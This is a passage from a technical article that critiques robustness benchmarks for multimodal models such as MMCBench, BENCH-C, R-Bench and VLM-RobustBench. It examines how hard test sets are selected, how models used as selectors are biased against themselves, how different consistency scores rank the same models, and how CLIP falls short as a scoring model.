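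For text-to-speech, Zhang and colleagues applied the same four scores to sentences from Common Voice 15.0, a public collection of about 1.75 million validated recordings and their texts.

Images and recordings have no wording to score, so the group used the outputs of existing models. They took 3 million images from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection that LAION filtered for attractive pictures, and damaged each one with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the middle severity. Three small captioning models, ViT-GPT2, BLIP Base and GIT Base, described the clean and damaged versions. The 1,000 images whose captions changed most became the hard set. This step is meant to save effort, but it takes a lot of work, because captioning 16 versions of 3 million images with three models produces 144 million captions.

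The recordings were chosen in a similar way. Three speech recognisers, SpeechT5, Wav2Vec2 Base and Whisper Base, transcribed clean and corrupted versions of recordings from Common Voice, and the group kept the 1,000 recordings whose transcripts changed most. For every task, the group also drew a random set from the same source. The hard images are one in 3,000 of those considered, and the hard recordings about one in 1,750, so neither set indicates how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

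### Is the hard set hard?

Zhang and colleagues cite lower scores on the hard sets as evidence that their selection works. Their published results under heavy corruption support this for speech recognition and, with one tie, for image captioning, but the results are different for the two tasks that start from text.

In text-to-speech, 13 of the 14 models score higher on the hard set than on the random set under heavy corruption, and 13 also do under light corruption. MMCBench multiplies the average cosine for each corruption by 100 and adds up the results, so the maximum for 23 corruptions is 2,300. Under heavy corruption, SpeechT5 scores 2,023 on the hard set and 2,007 on the random set, and the largest difference is 37 points, for XTTS v2. These differences are small, and the 13 results are not independent because every model read the same sentences, but there is no sign that the hard sentences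 are harder.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that corruption often changes only a few characters or words in the final transcript, and that their text encoder responds more to meaning than to such small changes. This could explain why the two sets score alike, but not why the hard set scores higher. Sentence length is a more likely reason, though nobody has tested it. Three of the four selection terms favour long or complex sentences, and one garbled word changes the overall meaning of a 20-word sentence less than that of a five-word sentence.

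Text-to-image results depend on which score is used. The input-output score compares each picture with the original caption. By this score, under heavy corruption, seven of the 27 models do better on the hard set than on the random set, 19 do worse and one ties. The top-ranked model, IF XL, scores 630 on the hard set and 577 on the random set, while the bottom-ranked model, Glide, scores 334 and 391. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between the two sets as narrower for the strongest models, but IF XL's gap is reversed.

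The output-only score compares each picture with the one the same model generates from the clean caption. On this score, IF XL does worse on the hard set (1444) than on the random set (1533), as do all the other models except Lafite. Corruption seems to change the pictures more on the hard set, yet the best generators' pictures still match their captions better there than on the random set.

A rich caption may give a good generator more details to get right, which raises the similarity even after some details are lost. A weak generator can't draw most of the details even from a clean caption. Scores for pictures drawn from the clean captions would test this. If IF XL already scored 60 points higher on the clean hard captions, a lead of 53 after corruption would be a slight loss. MMCBench's tables don't include this clean baseline for the input-output score, so they can't show how much of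 the difference comes from corruption.

### Models that help choose their own test

MMCBench used ViT-GPT2, BLIP Base and GIT Base to help choose its hard images, and it also ranks these three models. An image entered the hard set because the three models described it inconsistently, so their low scores on that set are partly a result of how the images were selected.

The table gives scores under heavy corruption, out of a maximum of 2,900, for the three selectors and some other captioners.

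| Captioner | Relation to the selectors | Input-output: random, hard (loss) | Output-only: random, hard (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP Base | Selector | 645, 468 (177) | 1887, 1192 (695) |
| GIT Base | Selector | 630, 468 (162) | 1769, 1232 (537) |
| ViT-GPT2 | Selector | 503, 357 (146) | 1918, 1262 (656) |
| BLIP Large | Larger version of a selector | 692, 558 (134) | 1983, 1487 (496) |
| GIT Large | Larger version of a selector | 696, 581 (115) | 1878, 1336 (542) |
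| UniDiffuser | None | 682, 539 (143) | 1894, 1484 (410) |
| LLaVA-v1.5 13B | None | 788, 736 (52) | 2275, 1956 (319) |

The pattern is clearest in the output-only score, where the three selectors and the two larger versions have the five biggest losses of all the captioners in the benchmark. One would expect this score to fall most, because the selection used almost the same measurement.

The selectors are also small, old models, and small models might lose more on hard images regardless of how the images were chosen. UniDiffuser provides a rough check because, like the selectors, it doesn't use a large language model, but it wasn't used to select the images. On random images, its output-only score is about the same as those of BLIP Base and ViT-GPT2. On the hard images, it scores 222 points above ViT-GPT2 and 292 above BLIP Base. This suggests that the selection itself lowered the selectors'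 scores considerably, although a single model is weak evidence. On the input-output score, however, UniDiffuser loses nearly as much as the selectors do. InstructBLIP with Flan-T5 XL loses 150 points, more than ViT-GPT2, but its score on the hard set looks inconsistent with its other results.

Researchers knew about this problem before MMCBench. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four sets of language questions with each of 18 models in turn, removing those that were easy for that model. The remaining questions were harder for almost every model, but the ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Models built on the same base as the filter usually fell several places, and none rose.

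In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) shows why the effect has a fixed direction when a panel of models is used to select the questions. Suppose a benchmark keeps only the questions that fewer than half of the panel solve. A model's answer affects whether a question is kept only when one more correct answer would bring the panel to that threshold. The question is then kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model solves it. If the benchmark scores the same answers it used for selection, the model's influence on selection can lower its own score but never raise it.

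The size of the penalty depends on the panel. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Li found that it averaged 4.07 percentage points with eight voting models and 0.39 with 96. About a third of the penalty remained when the models answered the same tasks in a prompt format not used in the vote. Models that had not voted also lost 0.66 points on average when half of an eight-model panel came from their family. MMCBench averages the changes in three models' captions instead of counting votes, so these figures don't apply to it. But three is a very small panel, and each model supplies a third of the score used to decide which images to keep.

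This matters for one of MMCBench's main findings, that captioners built on large language models withstand corruption better than other captioners. LLaVA-v1.5 13B leads BLIP Base on the input-output score by 268 points on the hard set but by 143 on the random set. Its lead on the output-only score also falls by about half, from 764 to 388. Some of the reported advantage on the hard set may therefore come from using small captioners to choose the images, but a clear advantage remains on the random set.

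The speech results show no such clear pattern. Under heavy corruption, the three selectors lose 94 points (Wav2Vec2 Base), 121 (SpeechT5) and 179 (Whisper Base) from the random set to the hard set. Whisper Large, which was not used to choose the recordings, loses 184. The Whisper family does look unusual. Apart from the smallest model, its members and the compressed models derived from them all lose between 177 and 186 points, while no other recogniser loses more than 152. This could be because Whisper Base was a selector, but Wav2Vec2 Base was also a selector, and it and its close relatives lose less than most.

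### BENCH-C

BENCH-C, the test set that Sui and colleagues built from their 4,000 questions, deals with several of these problems. They selected its questions with three small models (MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B) and then evaluated 13 other models. The candidate questions come from six existing benchmarks and cover subjects such as maps, charts, street scenes and spatial puzzles.

For each question, selector and corruption, the team recorded the model's answers at the five strengths. If the question has *K* options and π<sub>k</sub> is the share of the five answers that went to option *k*, the dispersion is

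$$G=\frac{K}{K-1}\left[1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\right]$$

Suppose a question has four options and the model answers A, A, A, B, B as the blur gets stronger. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and their squares add up to 0.52, so *G* is 4/3 × (1 − 0.52), or 0.64. If all five answers are the same, *G* is 0. A question's responsiveness is the average of *G* over all corruptions and selectors.

Sui and colleagues stress that dispersion differs from difficulty. A question that a model gives the same wrong answer to at every blur strength has a dispersion of 0, while an easy question can have a high dispersion if the answer varies with blur strength. The formula leaves out the answer to the clean image, so it can miss a change caused by the corruption. If the weakest blur changes a model's answer from A to B and it stays at B under stronger blur, the dispersion is 0.

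The team selected the questions in two stages. First, they dropped every question for which any selector had a dispersion of 0 under all 19 corruptions, which left 1,750. Then they scored the remaining questions for novelty, to keep near-identical questions from filling the final set. A program picked candidates one at a time, always taking the one whose image and wording were least like the average of those already taken. The team added each question's novelty to its responsiveness and kept the questions with above-average totals. This left 849 questions, or 80,655 corrupted image-question pairs.

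To see how much the result depended on each selector, they removed the selectors one at a time, repeated the selection and compared the outcome with the released set. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. It ranged from 0.710 to 0.749 when the 1,750 candidates stayed fixed, and from 0.606 to 0.685 when they also repeated the first stage. Removing MoonDream2 changed the set most, but still kept 641 of the 849 questions. No single selector determines the set, but about a quarter of it can depend on the choice of one small model. The check compares lists of questions and doesn't show whether the ranking of the 13 models would change.

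Sui and colleagues also measured how strongly models supported their answers. All 13 models output a probability for each option, so a drop in confidence in a correct answer is visible before the answer changes. The Robustness Alignment Score mainly measures whether a model's confidence moves closer to its correctness or further away. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 for a clean image and 0.6 for a blurred one, its accuracy hasn't changed, but its distance from full confidence in the right answer has grown from 0.1 to 0.4, so the score is −0.3. The score also penalizes models that become more confidently wrong or that improve while becoming less certain.

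| Clean answer | Answer after corruption | Share of all pairs | Average alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | −0.019 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | +0.462 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 |

The main finding is that mild corruption can raise accuracy while the support for the answers weakens. This can happen when corruption turns enough wrong answers into right ones to hide the harm to other answers. A model that starts guessing among four options, for example, will sometimes be right by chance. Sui and colleagues treat many of these corrections as instability because stronger corruption increased both the gains among initially wrong answers and the larger losses among initially right ones.

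However, such gains occur only under particular conditions. Averaged over all corruptions and strengths, all 13 models lost accuracy, from 4.0 percentage points for Falcon2 to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. The hidden weakening is also modest. Weighting the scores by the shares in the table gives an overall average of about −0.080, of which pairs that stayed right or stayed wrong contribute about −0.017. Roughly four-fifths of the measured damage therefore comes from answers that changed between right and wrong.

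Like MMCBench's hard sets, BENCH-C overstates how often corruption causes failures, and Sui and colleagues say that it should not be used to estimate natural failure rates. It probably also contains more lucky corrections than an ordinary set would, because the selection favours questions whose answers fluctuate.

### Choosing items for a new test

A tester who uses a hard set should also run a random set of similar size, testing both sets on clean inputs as a baseline and then with the same corruptions. The random set is the better guide to what users will experience if its source resembles their inputs. The hard set helps distinguish models that perform similarly on ordinary items. If the models rank differently on the two sets, the tester should report both rankings, because an average of the two sets has no clear meaning.

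The selectors should be models that the test will not rank. If this isn't possible, Li recommends reporting the selectors and their relatives separately from the other models. A larger panel reduces the penalty for a model's own vote, but in Li's experiments it did not remove the penalty that came from other models of the same family. Drawing new random corruptions for the main run also helps. Some items will have entered the hard set only because one unlucky draw hid the main object, and new draws will show which items are reliably difficult.

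Someone should then look at the selected items. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models left more questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed on. The same could happen with images, since a photograph without a clear subject may get a different caption after any small change. A formula can also pick items that nobody intended, such as the diagrams and posters in MMCBench's first selection.

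Another risk with public items is that a model trained on them may restore what the corruption removed, as the test with silenced numbers suggested. NVIDIA's Conformer-Transducer X-Large, which tops MMCBench's speech-to-text table, was trained on data that included Common Voice 8.0. MMCBench takes its recordings from version 15.0 of the same collection, so the model may have trained on some of them.

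Image generators may have a similar advantage. Stable Diffusion's training data included the 12 million LAION-Aesthetics images that Willison (2022) explored. MMCBench's captions describe images from the same parent collection, and its final filter favours images with high aesthetic scores, as LAION-Aesthetics does. Stable Diffusion may therefore have been trained on some of the images behind the test captions, though probably with the original web captions instead of BLIP's.

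A few hundred new items can help check whether familiarity with the public items affects a model's results. The tester can take photographs, record speakers and write captions after the models' release, and keep them off the internet. These items should resemble the public ones in subject and length, so that the two groups are about equally difficult when clean. If corruption harms a model's results much more on the new items than on the public ones, familiarity with the public ones is a likely reason.

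## Defining the consistency score

Running a model on the corrupted test items produces thousands of pictures, captions or transcripts, which a consistency score reduces to a single number. Researchers use several such scores, and two reasonable ones can rank the same models very differently.

### MMCBench's two formulas

Let *f* be the model, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>N</sub> the clean test items, and *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>K</sub> the corruptions. The function *e* turns any item into an embedding. The input-output score compares each clean input with the output for its corrupted version:

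$$S_{\text{in-out}}=100\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(e(x_i),\,e(f(c_k(x_i)))\big)$$

The output-only score replaces the clean input with the model's own output for that input:

$$S_{\text{out}}=100\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(e(f(x_i)),\,e(f(c_k(x_i)))\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 items in each set. Dividing a total by 100 and by the number of corruptions gives the mean cosine. The table shows this mean for the top model on each of their lists.

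| Task and score | Maximum | Top model | Total | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image, input-output | 2,300 | IF XL | 652 | 0.28 |
| Text-to-image, output-only | 2,300 | Lafite | 1,737 | 0.76 |
| Image-to-text, input-output | 2,900 | CogVLM | 857 | 0.30 |
| Image-to-text, output-only | 2,900 | InstructBLIP (Vicuna 13B) | 2,225 | 0.77 |
| Text-to-speech, output-only | 2,300 | SpeechT5 | 2,069 | 0.90 |
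| Speech-to-text, output-only | 1,600 | Conformer-Transducer XLarge | 1,442 | 0.90 |

Each total is the average of four runs, with the hard and random sets each tested under light and heavy corruption. IF XL's 652, for example, is the mean of 630, 722, 577 and 679. Every corruption counts equally, so larger families of corruptions have more influence on the total. Eleven of the 23 text corruptions change single characters, so almost half of a text-to-image total measures resistance to typing and scanning errors.

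For pictures and captions, *e* is CLIP's image or text encoder. For speech, it is the sentence encoder Sentence-T5, which needs text, so in the text-to-speech task a speech recogniser first transcribes the model's speech. The paper describes the comparison in two ways. In the method section, the transcript is compared with the original sentence, which would be an input-output score. In the results heading, it is compared with a transcript of the speech produced from the clean sentence, which is an output-only score. The second description fits the paper's label ("uni-modality"), but anyone reproducing the figures should check the code.

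### Why image-text totals stay far below the maximum

CLIP's cosines between images and captions are always low, so a total of 652 out of 2,300 does not mean the model failed. *Mind the Gap* (2022) found that CLIP places image and text embeddings in two completely separate regions of the shared space. CLIP's training only has to make true pairs score higher than false ones, which it can do without bringing the two regions together.

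Researchers disagree about the cause of the gap, though the practical consequence is the same under either explanation. *Mind the Gap* traces it partly to the start of training, when two encoders with different random weights already produce embeddings in different narrow cones. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the suspected causes in a simulation and still found a gap at the end, so it attributes the gap to the training method.

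The realistic maximum is probably around 0.3. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports an average CLIP similarity of 30.48 for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. CLIP similarity is usually multiplied by 100, so this is a cosine of about 0.30. A generator whose pictures matched their captions equally well would total about 700. IF XL reached 722 on the hard captions under light corruption.

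The floor is also above zero. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) generated pictures of 75 accidents and compared them with written accident reports. Pictures and reports of the same accident had a mean cosine of 0.243, and mismatched pairs had 0.178, nearly three quarters as much. All the pictures showed roadworks, so even the mismatched pairs had something in common, which must have raised their score.

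Those numbers come from OpenAI's CLIP weights, but MMCBench uses a version that LAION trained on other data, and its floor is probably lower. Glide, the weakest generator, scored 334, or 0.145, on the hard captions under heavy corruption, and its pictures are unlikely to have fitted their captions worse than randomly chosen ones would. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) found an average similarity close to zero between COCO images and captions, compared with about 0.3 between images and other images, or between captions and other captions.

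If unrelated pictures have a cosine of 0.3 with one another, a generator that ignored its prompts could score 690 points on the output-only score, more than IF XL's total on the input-output score, so 652 and 1,737 can't be compared. The output-only score also relies on similarities that CLIP never learned directly. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that CLIP's training compares images only with captions.

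### Consistent and wrong

Lafite, an image generator from 2021, has the highest output-only score of the 27 generators in MMCBench. It ranks 26th on the input-output score, ahead of only Glide. Its pictures hardly change when the caption is damaged, but they match the caption poorly even when it is intact. A model can therefore get a high output-only score even if its outputs are always wrong in the same way.

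Lafite is the extreme case, but the two scores disagree about many other models too. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2572}{27\times 728}\approx 0.21$$

Leaving Lafite out raises the correlation only to 0.34. Karlo ranks 9th on the input-output score but last on the output-only score, and Stable Diffusion v2 drops from 5th to 22nd. A fast version of Dreamshaper rises from 25th to 7th.

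Chance may explain some of these moves. Most image generators start from random noise, so two pictures from the same correct caption will differ if the noise differs. The output-only score treats that difference as inconsistency, so a generator with varied pictures scores lower than one whose pictures all look alike. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the noise the same. A tester can keep it the same, or can generate two pictures from each clean caption and use their similarity as the practical maximum for that model. A tester can measure the minimum just as easily, by comparing the picture from each corrupted caption with the pictures from other clean captions. If Lafite scored nearly as high on that comparison, its first place would mean only that its pictures resemble one another.

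The two scores agree better for captioning, with a correlation of about 0.71 across the 38 captioners in both of MMCBench's lists. Some of these models are so weak that they rank near the bottom on any measure, which raises the correlation. However, CogVLM ranks 1st on the input-output score and 21st on the output-only score, and ShareGPT4V ranks 3rd and 20th. Nobody has tested why, but these models may write longer, more detailed descriptions, which leave more room for two captions of the same photograph to differ.

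### The missing clean baseline

The input-output score has the opposite fault, because it rises with the quality of a model's pictures as well as with their consistency. A total of 652 could come from an excellent generator whose pictures get much worse when the input contains typing errors, or from a mediocre one whose pictures barely change.

MMCBench's tables lack the clean baseline that would separate the two cases, so the nearest substitute is the drop in score from light to heavy corruption. The table shows this drop for the random captions. Its last column recalculates the drop assuming that unrelated pictures and captions have a cosine similarity of 0.10, in which case even unrelated pairs would score 230 points.

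| Generator (input-output rank) | Light | Heavy | Points lost | Loss, counted from 0 | Loss, counted from 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF XL (1st) | 679 | 577 | 102 | 15.0% | 22.7% |
| Stable Diffusion v2 (5th) | 657 | 532 | 125 | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Lafite (26th) | 558 | 474 | 84 | 15.1% | 25.6% |
| Glide (27th) | 465 | 391 | 74 | 15.9% | 31.5% |

With zero as the baseline, the best generator and the two worst lose almost the same share of their scores, and Stable Diffusion v2 loses a larger share than any of them. This is only a hint that a high ranking reflects good images more than resistance to corruption. The comparison starts at light corruption, and a model may already have lost most of what it could lose by then.

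The percentages can also mislead. A percentage loss makes sense for a quantity with a true zero, such as weight or the number of correct answers. With CLIP cosines, where zero falls depends partly on arbitrary features of the model. Moving it from 0 to 0.10 makes Glide less steady than Stable Diffusion v2 instead of steadier, and the order reverses at only about 0.08. Comparing losses in raw points doesn't solve the problem, since Glide then loses the least of all the generators, perhaps because its score was so low to begin with.

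A better figure uses two baselines, the clean score and the score for unrelated pairs:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{S_{\text{corrupted}}-S_{\text{unrelated}}}{S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Neither baseline takes much extra work. The output-only score already requires an output for every clean input, so the clean baseline needs only one more comparison per item. For the other baseline, the tester shuffles the captions and scores the same pictures again. However, the formula becomes unstable when a model is so weak that its clean score is barely above the floor.

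### R-Bench: correctness first, then stability

Scores based on correct answers avoid the problem of the missing zero. Li and colleagues define two such scores for R-Bench. Let *G* be the correct answer, *I* the clean image, *I′* the distorted image, and "Score" the agreement between two answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

$$R_a=\text{Score}(G,f(I'))$$

$$R_r=\text{Score}(G,f(I))\times\text{Score}(f(I),f(I'))$$

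Absolute robustness, *R<sub>a</sub>*, measures how well the model does on distorted images. Relative robustness, *R<sub>r</sub>*, counts a stable answer only if the model answered correctly on the clean image. R-Bench ranks models by the average of the two.

Two invented models show how these differ from plain agreement. Each answers 100 multiple-choice questions about clean photographs and then about blurred ones.

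- Model A gets 90 right when clean. After blurring, 72 of these stay right and 18 become wrong. Of the 10 it had wrong, 3 become right, 5 keep the same wrong answer and 2 change to another wrong answer.
- Model B gets 50 right when clean. After blurring, 48 stay right and 2 become wrong. Of the 50 it had wrong, 1 becomes right, 47 keep the same wrong answer and 2 change to another wrong answer.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
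|---|---|---|
| Same answer before and after (output-only) | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Absolute robustness | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Relative robustness | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| R-Bench average | 0.735 | 0.485 |
| Fall in accuracy | 15 points | 1 point |
| Right answers kept | 80% | 96% |

B scores far higher than A on plain agreement, mostly because it repeats 47 mistakes. R-Bench corrects this and ranks A higher. But blur affects B less, and neither of R-Bench's scores reflects that. Relative robustness can never exceed the clean score, because the clean score is one of the two numbers multiplied to get it. It therefore measures both quality and stability, despite its name.

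The same multiplication keeps the caption scores low. GPT-4o, the strongest of the 20 models that Li and colleagues tested in 2024, had an absolute score of about 0.41 on captions and a relative score of about 0.22. Even with identical captions for the clean and distorted images, its relative score could not have exceeded its clean score. People who captioned the distorted images scored only 0.425.

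The overall rankings for absolute and relative robustness differ less than MMCBench's, though some models' positions change considerably. GPT-4o leads both, with 0.635 for absolute robustness and 0.491 for relative. mPLUG-Owl3 ranks 11th for absolute robustness and 3rd for relative, while MiniCPM falls from 8th to 17th.

In multiple choice, where each comparison counts as 0 or 1, the gap between the two scores should equal the share of questions that the model got right only after the damage. The gap is 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 14 for MiniCPM, which is oddly large if those answers were lucky guesses. When the tested model doesn't reply with a plain letter, a GPT model decides whether two answers agree, and its separate decisions may not always be consistent.

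Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with five people, using absolute robustness only.

| Task | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.735 | 0.909 |
| Short open questions | 0.712 | 0.678 |
| Captions | 0.414 | 0.425 |

The multiple-choice gap is large, though R-Bench's main results imply a score of 0.777 for GPT-4o on the same task, which would narrow it. GPT-4o did better than people on open questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which different people can reasonably answer in different ways. The comparison doesn't include either side's scores on undamaged photographs, so it doesn't show how much of the multiple-choice gap comes from the damage. GPT-4o may have trailed on those photographs as well.

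### Is the criticism of MMCBench fair?

In R-Bench, Li and colleagues criticize MMCBench, arguing that a difference between clean and corrupted outputs "can only be referred to as similarity, rather than robustness", because a poor model whose errors happen to agree would get a perfect score. They call this measure even less reasonable than accuracy on distorted images alone.

The argument is correct, as Lafite shows, but Zhang and colleagues had already made it in their introduction and in their discussion of Lafite. For images, their main ranking uses the input-output score, which compares a caption with the original photograph and so penalises a captioner that is reliably wrong. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the output-only score. It has more force for speech, where MMCBench relies on that score and so does not penalise a recogniser that always mistranscribes a name in the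 same way.

R-Bench's own scores have some of the faults it lists. Absolute robustness is accuracy on distorted images, which Li and colleagues object to when others use it alone. R-Bench's scores also require a correct answer for every item, which people wrote or checked for 1,485 questions, whereas MMCBench can use any caption, photograph or recording. A tester without an answer key can adapt the idea behind relative robustness by first dropping the items on which the model's clean output fits its input no better than a shuffled one. Lafite, for example, would then be scored only on the captions it can draw.

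### Dividing by a reference model

A different difficulty arises when a test has many corruptions of unequal strength. A few very destructive ones can dominate the average. ImageNet-C's solution is to divide a model's errors by those of a fixed reference model on the same corruption. Let *E*<sub>f</sub>(*c*, *s*) be the error rate of model *f* under corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *E*<sub>r</sub>(*c*, *s*) that of the reference model. The corruption error is then

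$$CE(c)=\frac{\sum_s E_f(c,s)}{\sum_s E_r(c,s)}$$

and the mean corruption error is the average over all corruptions. A value of 100% means as many errors as the reference model, and lower is better. The figure of 77% for ResNet-50 against AlexNet was a score of this kind.

*VLM-RobustBench* applies the formula to current models, with Gemma-3-12B as the reference on MMBench because it had the lowest clean accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best mean corruption error, at 62.9%. But its error rate on clean images was 9.3% against Gemma's 14.7%, already a ratio of 63%. For five of the eight models compared with Gemma, the mean corruption error is within 1.5 percentage points of the ratio of clean error rates. A buyer can use the score to see which model will make fewer mistakes, but here it adds little to clean accuracy.

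Hendrycks and Dietterich anticipated this with a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing:

$$\text{Relative }CE(c)=\frac{\sum_s \big(E_f(c,s)-E_f^{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_s \big(E_r(c,s)-E_r^{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

If B is the reference for the two invented models, A's corruption error is 49%, because A makes 25 errors on the blurred photographs and B makes 51. In the relative version, A's result is 1,500%, because the blur adds 15 errors for A and only 1 for B. Both figures are accurate and describe the same 100 questions. The second is so large because the blur hardly affected B, which makes B a poor choice of reference.

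### Dividing by what the image contributes

Damage to an image can't lower accuracy much when a model can answer most of the questions without it, as on MMMU-Pro. *VLM-RobustBench* adjusts for this by also running each model without the images. The visual gain is the accuracy that the image adds, and the relative corruption error is the share of that gain that a corruption destroys:

$$VG=\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}$$

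$$RCE=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{VG}\times 100\%$$

A value of 100% means the damaged image helps the model no more than having no image. The measure is calculated much like the "share kept" above, with the no-image run as the floor, and it has the same weakness when the gain is small.

On MMMU-Pro, the set of university questions, the image adds only 7.1 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy. The model's mean relative corruption error is −6.8%, meaning that it did better on average with corrupted images than with clean ones. The improvement in accuracy is about half a point, or two to three questions out of 532. *VLM-RobustBench* treats the negative value as confirmation that the model makes minimal use of the images. The low visual gain is enough to support that reading, and the minus sign could easily be due to chance.

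The same small denominator inflates losses. The strongest upsampling and the strongest elastic distortion both produce losses above 100% for this model, and the paper calls them "truly adversarial". They lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, when the image had added 7.1, and the difference between those figures is fewer than two questions. On MMBench, where the image adds 48.2 points for the same model, a fall of 7.4 points would have given a loss of 15%.

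Comparisons between the two question sets need similar care. Gemma-3-12B has a mean relative corruption error of 24.2% on MMMU-Pro, compared with 7.7% for InternVL3.5-4B on MMBench, but Gemma lost fewer points of accuracy (about 2.6, compared with about 3.5). The paper defends dividing by the visual gain on the ground that every gain in its experiments was above 7 points, but that only guarantees that the calculation is possible. With a few hundred questions, a gain of 7 points is uncertain, so a tester should report the loss in points next to the percentage.

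### Counting only what the model got right

The most direct measure of harm is the percentage of a model's correct answers on clean inputs that stay correct after the inputs are corrupted. In the invented example, this is the "right answers kept" figure, 80% for A and 96% for B. A model can't raise this percentage by repeating the same wrong answer, because the measure includes only questions it answered correctly on clean inputs.

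It also reveals harm that lucky corrections hide, as they did in BENCH-C, because a fall in accuracy is the difference between two flows:

$$\text{fall in accuracy}=P(\text{right, then wrong})-P(\text{wrong, then right})$$

On MMMU-Pro, weak corruptions turned 2.16% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.74% from wrong to right, averaged over models and corruptions. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, although almost 4% of the answers switched. On MMBench, strong corruptions turned 6.33% of answers from right to wrong and 1.78% from wrong to right, so the gains offset a much smaller share of the losses.

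The denominator of a consistency score has to be stated. *VLM-RobustBench* reports "flip rates" of 36.3% and 32.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B under the strongest upsampling, in two tables that define the term in nearly the same words. The model answered 90.2% of the clean questions correctly, and 32.4% divided by 0.902 is roughly 36.3%. The higher figure is apparently the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, and the lower figure counts those answers as a share of all questions. By the first measure, the model kept about 64% of its correct answers.

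Two biases remain. First, some correct answers on clean inputs are lucky guesses, which any corruption is likely to change, so a weak model that guesses often may seem more fragile than it is. Second, each model is scored on a different set of questions. Model A's 90 include difficult ones that B never got right, and correct answers to difficult questions are probably easier to disrupt. Restricting the comparison to questions that both models answered correctly removes the second bias but leaves mostly easy questions.

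### Which score answers which question

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How good are the outputs when inputs are damaged? | Input-output score, or accuracy on corrupted items | An answer key, for accuracy only |
| How much does damage change what the model produces? | Output-only score | A repeat run on clean inputs, to measure chance variation |
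| How much quality does the damage cost? | Share kept between the clean score and the floor | Clean and shuffled baselines |
| How often does damage spoil a right answer? | Right answers kept | An answer key and results for each item |
| Which model makes fewer errors across corruptions of unequal strength? | Mean corruption error | An answer key and a reference model |
| How much of the image's contribution is lost? | Relative corruption error | A run without images, and a large visual gain |

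Someone choosing a model for a product will usually care most about the first question. On blurred photographs, model A gives 75 right answers and B gives 49, so A is more useful even though B is steadier. A developer trying to make A more robust should track the fourth question, because further training could raise A's overall accuracy while blur still made a fifth of its right answers wrong. Cross-modal agreement has its own measures, such as the render-equivalence rate. When the calculation uses embeddings instead of an answer key, the result is only as reliable as the scoring model.

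## Checking the model that does the scoring

MMCBench's scores depend on CLIP, Sentence-T5 and, for synthetic speech, the 2020 recogniser wav2vec2. An error that the scoring model fails to detect does not lower the tested model's score.

### What CLIP similarity misses

A damaged caption often leads an image generator to draw the right objects in the wrong number or arrangement. The band might have only one woman, or the man might wear blue in front of a black wall. CLIP is particularly weak at detecting such errors. Each example in the Winoground test has two images and two captions that use the same words in different orders. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that models of CLIP's type match the captions to the images only slightly better than chance.

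*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) changed one word in a caption and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the new word from CLIP's embedding, with plain word counts as the baseline. The embedding kept 94% of the word-count signal for colours but only 19% for spatial relations. The figure for relations rose to 52% when the caption consisted of the edited sentence alone, so surrounding text makes the loss worse. After an edit to a spatial relation, CLIP scored the original caption above the edited one for its picture in only 34% of cases. It scored 69% on SugarCrepe, another test of relations, so the size of the weakness depends on the test.

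CLIP also handles numbers and negation poorly. It counts small groups better than large ones, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) links this to caption writers, who tend to use "several" or "group of" for larger numbers. The same study found that CLIP ignores negation completely. It failed on negated attributes when it recognised the attribute, and succeeded when it didn't. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces this partly to training batches, which rarely contain both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". Negation probably matters little for MMCBench's captions, which describe what is in a picture, but it matters for a product whose users ask for "no text" or "no people".

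More training data may not solve all of this. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) offers a proof that a CLIP-type space can't accurately represent both the distances between locations and the relations between objects.

### Captions that exceed the text limit

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 60 English words. MMCBench asks captioners to describe each image in as much detail as possible, and many language models write far more than 60 words. Zhang and colleagues don't mention the limit when they describe the scoring. If their software cut off the excess, as is common, nothing after the first few sentences affected the score, so a captioner could invent a second car in its fifth sentence without losing points.

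Long-CLIP extends the limit to 248 tokens. According to *β-CLIP* (2025), it keeps the codes for the first 20 word positions and stretches the other 57 to cover 228. *UPME* (2025) instead scores several overlapping 77-token segments and averages the results. The segments start a fifth of the available range apart, so they leave gaps once a text exceeds 462 tokens.

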